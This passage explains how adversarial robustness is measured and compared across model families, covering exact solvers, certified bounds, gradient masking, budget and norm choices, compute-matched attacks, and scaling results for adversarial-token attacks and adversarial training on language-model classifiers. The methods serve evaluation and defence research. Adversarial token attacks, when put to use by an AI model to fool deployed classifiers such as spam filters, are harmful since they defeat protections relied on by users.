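More attacks can tighten the upper bound on the adversarial distance r*, but they cannot give a lower bound. An exact solver finds r* itself. In a network built from max(0, z), every hidden unit is either on or off at a given input. For a fixed on-off pattern, the scores are linear, so the smallest change that alters the answer is easy to compute. The solver searches over these patterns, ruling out large groups at a time. A network with k units can have up to 2ᵏ patterns, so the method suits small networks. Solvers for trees work in a similar way, but a Gaussian kernel machine has no linear pieces to search over.

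A certified bound is cheaper. It replaces the model with a simpler one that is at least as easy to fool, and proves that even this model keeps its answer within some distance. The price is looseness. Take the score

f(x) = 0.5 + max(0, x) − max(0, x),

which is always 0.5 and so never changes sign. A simple method that bounds each unit separately does not notice that the two terms cancel. For inputs between −r and r, it can prove only that the score is at least 0.5 − r. The guaranteed radius at x = 0 is then 0.5, although no adversarial example exists at any distance.

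A certificate and a successful attack together bound r* from below and above. For the four-pixel kernel machine with σ = 1, the guaranteed radius was 0.33. If an attack found an adversarial change of length 0.75, r* would lie between 0.33 and 0.75 (the true value is 0.70). Robust accuracy can be bounded in the same way. If 40 of 100 images have a guarantee at some budget and an attack within that budget fools 35 others, robust accuracy at that budget is between 40% and 65%.

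The range is narrow for some networks. Uesato and colleagues cite exact results showing that projected gradient descent was close to optimal on small networks. Only the upper end has been measured for the kernel machines that Yadav and colleagues compared.

### Reliable attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on a procedure that works for every kind of model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026) still describes robustness tests as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. *Auto-ART*, a review from April 2026, describes the treatment of gradient masking as "still evolving", with no single procedure for deterministic, randomized, multimodal and agentic systems.

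The review describes two recent cases. In the first, attackers had been computing incorrect gradients through some defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each input. The DiffBreak tool now supplies correct gradients. In the second, TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain training settings. This is a reason for caution when using adversarially trained networks as a fixed standard of comparison.

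Trying more kinds of change can also reveal failures that a single attack misses. *Auto-ART* reports on a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but the models did worse than random guessing when scored on their worst result across attacks.

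## How should attacks be compared across different kinds of model?

Two researchers could rank the same models in opposite orders even if every attack found the true adversarial distance, because they might choose different perturbation budgets, norms, test inputs or versions of each model. Real attacks are imperfect, so the researchers also have to decide how long an attack may run.

### Two models whose curves cross

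The numbers in this example are invented. Two classifiers, A and B, label the same ten images, and an attacker knows the exact adversarial distance of each image in L-infinity, in units of 1/255:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 10 | wrong |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 24 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

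"Wrong" means the model misclassifies the image without any attack. A's distances are all similar, while B has some very fragile images and some very robust ones. If we plot robust accuracy against the budget, A's curve starts higher but falls steeply, and the two curves cross at a budget of 7.

| Summary | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% | A |
| Robust accuracy at 4 | 90% | 40% | A |
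| Robust accuracy at 6 | 50% | 40% | A |
| Share of initially correct images still correct at 6 | 56% | 57% | B |
| Robust accuracy at 8 | 30% | 40% | B |
| Median distance, wrong images counted as 0 | 6.5 | 3 | A |
| Mean distance, wrong images counted as 0 | 6.4 | 6.8 | B |
| Median distance on the seven images both get right | 6 | 9 | B |

The mean distance equals the area under the robust-accuracy curve, because each image adds a tenth to the curve's height at every budget below its distance. B leads on this measure only because of image 7. If that image's distance were 19 instead of 24, B's mean would be 6.3 and A would lead.

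### Budget and norm

Curves also cross on real networks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) attacked 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks and ten defended ImageNet networks, and estimated the whole curve for each. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained only against L-infinity changes kept 70.3% accuracy. Another, trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together, kept 58.9% but had a slightly larger area under its curve. Across a range of L2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking by robust accuracy.

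They propose an index that doesn't require choosing a budget. It divides a model's area by the area for a hypothetical model whose distance on each image is the largest found for any real model. In the example above, these largest distances average 9.5, so A scores 67% and B 72%. All models share the same divisor, so the index ranks them in the same order as their mean distances. It therefore gives equal weight to all budgets, including those large enough for anyone to see the change, and a few very robust images can decide the ranking.

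Changing the norm can change a model's rank on this index as much as changing the budget can. The network that ranked first under L-infinity ranked 16th of 20 under L2. A network trained against L1 perturbations ranked first under L1 and 16th under L-infinity.

All of these figures are for attacks that succeed if the model gives any wrong class. Attacks that must produce a particular wrong class need larger changes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the factor varies with the images and the target class, so a ranking should not mix the two kinds of attack. An attack may still aim at one wrong class after another as it searches, as long as any wrong answer counts as a success.

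### Clean accuracy and tuning

The share of all images that a model still gets right shows how well it would work under attack. The share of initially correct images that remain correct isolates the effect of the attack. At a budget of 6, these two measures rank A and B differently. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, point out that areas under the curves are not directly comparable between models with different clean accuracies.

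One remedy is to count only the images that every model classifies correctly, as Yadav and colleagues did when they compared single images. But the result then depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose we add a third classifier that gets only images 1, 2 and 3 right. The common set shrinks from seven images to those three, and A, which trailed B on the seven, now leads on each of the three.

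Fawzi and colleagues define adversarial distance without using the true label, so even a misclassified image has one. Their measure describes how stable a classifier's answers are, whether right or wrong, and they treat a larger value as a sign of a better classifier only when the classifiers compared have similar error rates.

A better remedy is to train several versions of each model and compare those with equal clean accuracy. Most families have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness, such as a kernel's length scale. Here are some more invented figures:

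| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel machine, short length scale | 88% | 60% |
| Kernel machine, long length scale | 91% | 45% |
| Network, strong penalty on its weights | 91% | 50% |
| Network, weak penalty | 93% | 35% |

If we choose the version with the highest clean accuracy from each family, the kernel machine leads by 45% to 35%. At a clean accuracy of 91% for both, the network leads by 50% to 45%. If we choose the most robust version of each, the kernel machine leads again, by 60% to 50%. Yadav and colleagues chose by clean accuracy. That suits a user who wants the most accurate model and wonders how fragile it is, but it doesn't show how robust a family can be at a given accuracy.

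Choosing between versions of a model by their robust accuracy under a weak attack would favour gradient masking, because the attack fails most often on versions that stall its search. The tuning attack should therefore be as strong as the attack in the final test, but use different images. Each model family should also get the same number of trial settings, since more trials give a better chance of finding a good one.

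### Units of distance

Dividing each adversarial distance by the dataset's average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class matters when we compare results across datasets. It cannot change a ranking within one dataset, because every distance is divided by the same number. The adversarial distance of Fawzi and colleagues' most robust support vector machine was 44% of this average on digits and 15% on photographs. The machine therefore did much worse on photographs, even after allowing for how close together the classes were.

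Dividing the length of a change by the length of the input gives the change as a percentage, but that percentage depends on which colour counts as zero. If black is 0 and white is 1, an image with 100 white pixels and 684 black ones has length 10, so a change of length 1 is 10% of it. If we swap black and white, the length becomes 26.2 and the same change is 3.8%, even though a classifier adapted to the swapped images would be exactly as easy to fool as before. This measure is safe only when all inputs use the same coding and have similar lengths.

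The ratio of a model's random-noise distance to its adversarial distance measures the shape of the boundary, not the model's robustness. The random-noise distance here is the length at which random noise changes the model's answer 1% of the time. For a 784-pixel image and a flat boundary, the ratio is 12 wherever the boundary lies, so if the random-noise distance is 24, a flat boundary would be 2 away. If an attack finds an adversarial change of length 0.5, the wrong class extends towards the image in a narrow region that noise rarely hits. If the shortest change it finds has length 6, either the boundary curves around the image or the attack has missed a shorter change.

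To compare two models on the same input, we can divide one model's adversarial distance by the other's. The units cancel, and so does much of the difference between easy and hard inputs. But averaging these ratios is misleading. On the seven images that A and B both classify correctly, B's distance is on average 1.36 times A's, and A's is on average 1.18 times B's. Each model appears more robust than the other because a ratio of 2 raises an average more than a ratio of ½ lowers it. The median avoids this problem, since B's median ratio to A is 1.5 and A's to B is the reciprocal, two thirds.

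### Attacks at equal cost

An attack that runs longer usually finds smaller changes, so a comparison needs a common limit. Some attacks query the model several times per gradient step, so Cinà and colleagues counted every forward pass, which computes the scores, and every backward pass, which computes a gradient. They allowed 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of these on four ImageNet networks.

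For each image they recorded the smallest change that any attack found, and treated these as the results of an ideal attack. Let ρ be the network's clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the ideal attack brings robust accuracy to zero. An attack's score is

(ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the ideal curve),

where both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the ideal on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. For model A above, ρε₀ is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the ideal area is 6.4. If an attack's curve has an area of 7, it scores 2/2.6, or 77%.

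On CIFAR-10, the best attacks scored 98.4% under a limit on the number of altered values, 93.2% under L1, 92.9% under L2 and 97.6% under L-infinity. No single attack found the smallest change on every image.

The same attack can score very differently in different implementations. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, an adaptive form of projected gradient descent scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in a popular software library. The library version restarted the search five times instead of once, which used up the allowance before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L2, two versions of this attack that differed mainly in their loss scored 95.9% and 36.2%. If a researcher attacked a network with one version and a kernel machine with the other, the difference between the implementations could easily exceed any difference between the models.

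Using identical code does not guarantee a fair test either, because an attack can be close to ideal on one model and much weaker on another. This happens even among networks. On one network that Scionis and colleagues tested under L2, AutoAttack and their own combination of attacks both gave a robust accuracy of 7.4%. On another, AutoAttack gave 20.3%, while their combination gave only 15.5%. A comparison across families should therefore report how close the attack came to the best known distance for each family, though this score depends on which attacks were tried. Both benchmarks use only gradient attacks on networks, so neither could score a decision tree fairly without other attacks.

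To save effort, Scionis and colleagues also suggest rejecting a new model without further tests if its measured curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000. The tester keeps the smallest change found so far, so extra queries on the new model can't raise its curve. But a better attack on the established model could reverse the order, so this shortcut doesn't prove which model is more robust.

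The same number of queries can take very different amounts of computation on different models. A kernel machine with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels needs about 47 million multiplications per query just to measure the distances, while a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and ten outputs needs about 0.8 million in total. If both attacks get the same computation, the one on the network can make about 60 times as many queries, and the kernel machine will look more robust only because it is slow. Slow queries do hinder an attacker, but they don't show where the model's decision boundary lies.

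Models can also differ in how much computation an attack needs, even when its final success rate is about the same. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on each of two language models, but needed three times as much computation on one as on the other to reach a success rate of 50%.

### Attack and defence across model sizes

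In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation both the attacker and the defender used. They turned language models into two-class classifiers for six tasks, such as detecting spam or telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The models were Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The attacker could add a few tokens (short pieces of text) to the input, and an attack counted as a success only if it made the model misclassify an input it had previously classified correctly.

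They expressed computation as a share of the amount used in pretraining, the model's original training on general text. Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and the number of operations in an attack step is also proportional to N. All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so a given number of attack steps on the same text uses the same share at every model size.

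Without adversarial training, larger models were often harder to fool, but not reliably. Against the film-review classifiers, a gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Attack success rose smoothly with computation κ, roughly as

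success rate / failure rate = c · κᵃ,

where c and a depend on the model and task. If a is 0.5, an attacker has to quadruple the computation to double the odds of success.

Adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total. Howe and colleagues then examined how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate. At every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed, so the attacker had the advantage. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it might eventually reverse, though this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested. Models trained against adversarial tokens at the end of the text gained little protection against tokens at the start.

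*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) is a preregistered reanalysis of data from the adversarial training of eight sizes of Pythia model, up to 2.6 billion parameters. On the spam task, the computation needed to reduce attack success to 10%, while keeping clean accuracy within two points of its starting value, grew as N^0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), where N is the number of parameters. Pretraining computation grows as N, so defence required about 0.3% as much computation as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. This is consistent with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models take more computation to defend, because the absolute amount still rises with size. The exponent is uncertain because the number of training rounds in the original study also changed with size, from 60 for the smallest model to five for the largest models. For the four smallest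 models, which had the same number of rounds, the estimated exponent was 0.25 (interval −0.37 to 0.87).

### What blind random search adds

Howe and colleagues included a blind baseline that adds ten random tokens and redraws all of them up to 1,280 times. Their guided attack tests 128 candidates per step, and on models without defensive training it ran for two or ten steps, depending on the task. Ten steps test 1,280 candidates, the same number as the baseline, so any difference in success comes from the guidance, not from more tries. The guided attack takes somewhat more computation because it also needs gradients.

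Random search is a useful baseline because it works the same way on every kind of model. If it often succeeds within the budget, the model is generally unstable, and the model's errors under a directed attack are not evidence of a special weakness. If random search almost never succeeds but directed search does, the weakness is confined to directions that random search rarely finds. If neither succeeds, the model may be robust or the directed attack may be poor. If random search succeeds where directed search fails, the directed attack is faulty.

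When all n random tries fail, the chance of success per try is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.23% for 1,280 tries. This limit is weak evidence about directed attacks, as training experiments confirm. When Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on random tokens, the guided attack's success rate against small models fell only from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved less. In Canale's analysis, no model of any size trained this way reached the 10% target.

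### A protocol for comparing model families

1. **Fix the rules before attacking.** Choose two norms, a range of budgets that covers the whole fall in robust accuracy, and a set of test inputs, and count any wrong class as a success. Give each family the same number of trial settings. Keep the version with the best clean accuracy, and another whose clean accuracy matches the other families. Train each version several times from different random starts where training involves chance. A gap between families that is no larger than the gap between repeated runs is not evidence of a difference.

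2. **Run blind random search on every model**, with the same changes and the same number of tries. This measures general instability. It also gives an estimate of where a flat boundary would be, which later attacks should match or beat.

3. **Run several directed attacks and keep the smallest change found for each input.** Use the same code for every model that has gradients, with at least two different losses, and add a score-guided random search for all models. Then add an attack suited to each family, such as an exact solver for trees or an attack on the ratio of scores for narrow kernels. Each success gives an upper bound on the adversarial distance, and agreement between very different attacks makes masking less likely.

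4. **Double the query limit until the distances stop falling.** Record computation as well. If one model's distances are still falling, the comparison isn't finished. If they have levelled off, more of the same search is unlikely to help, but a different search still might. The cost of reaching a given success rate shows how much work an attacker has to do, which is a separate question from how close the adversarial examples are.

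5. **Compute a guaranteed radius wherever a method exists.** A radius longer than a change that fools the other model settles the order on that input. Without a guarantee, the result is a ranking under the attacks tried.

6. **Report whole curves, for all inputs and for those that every model gets right.** If one curve is higher at every budget, the ranking does not depend on the budget, though it still depends on the norm and the attacks. If the curves cross, state the budget at which they do. Give the median ratio of distances on shared inputs, with an interval obtained by resampling the inputs. A ratio above 1 on most inputs means that the advantage is widespread and doesn't come from a few very robust examples.

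7. **Change one thing at a time before naming a cause.** If a kernel machine still leads at matched clean accuracy, with comparable tuning and attacks that come equally close to the best known distances, the result supports a real difference between the models tested. To attribute it to the kernel form, the researcher also has to vary the loss, the length scale and the amount of feature learning separately, and repeat the test on other kinds of data.
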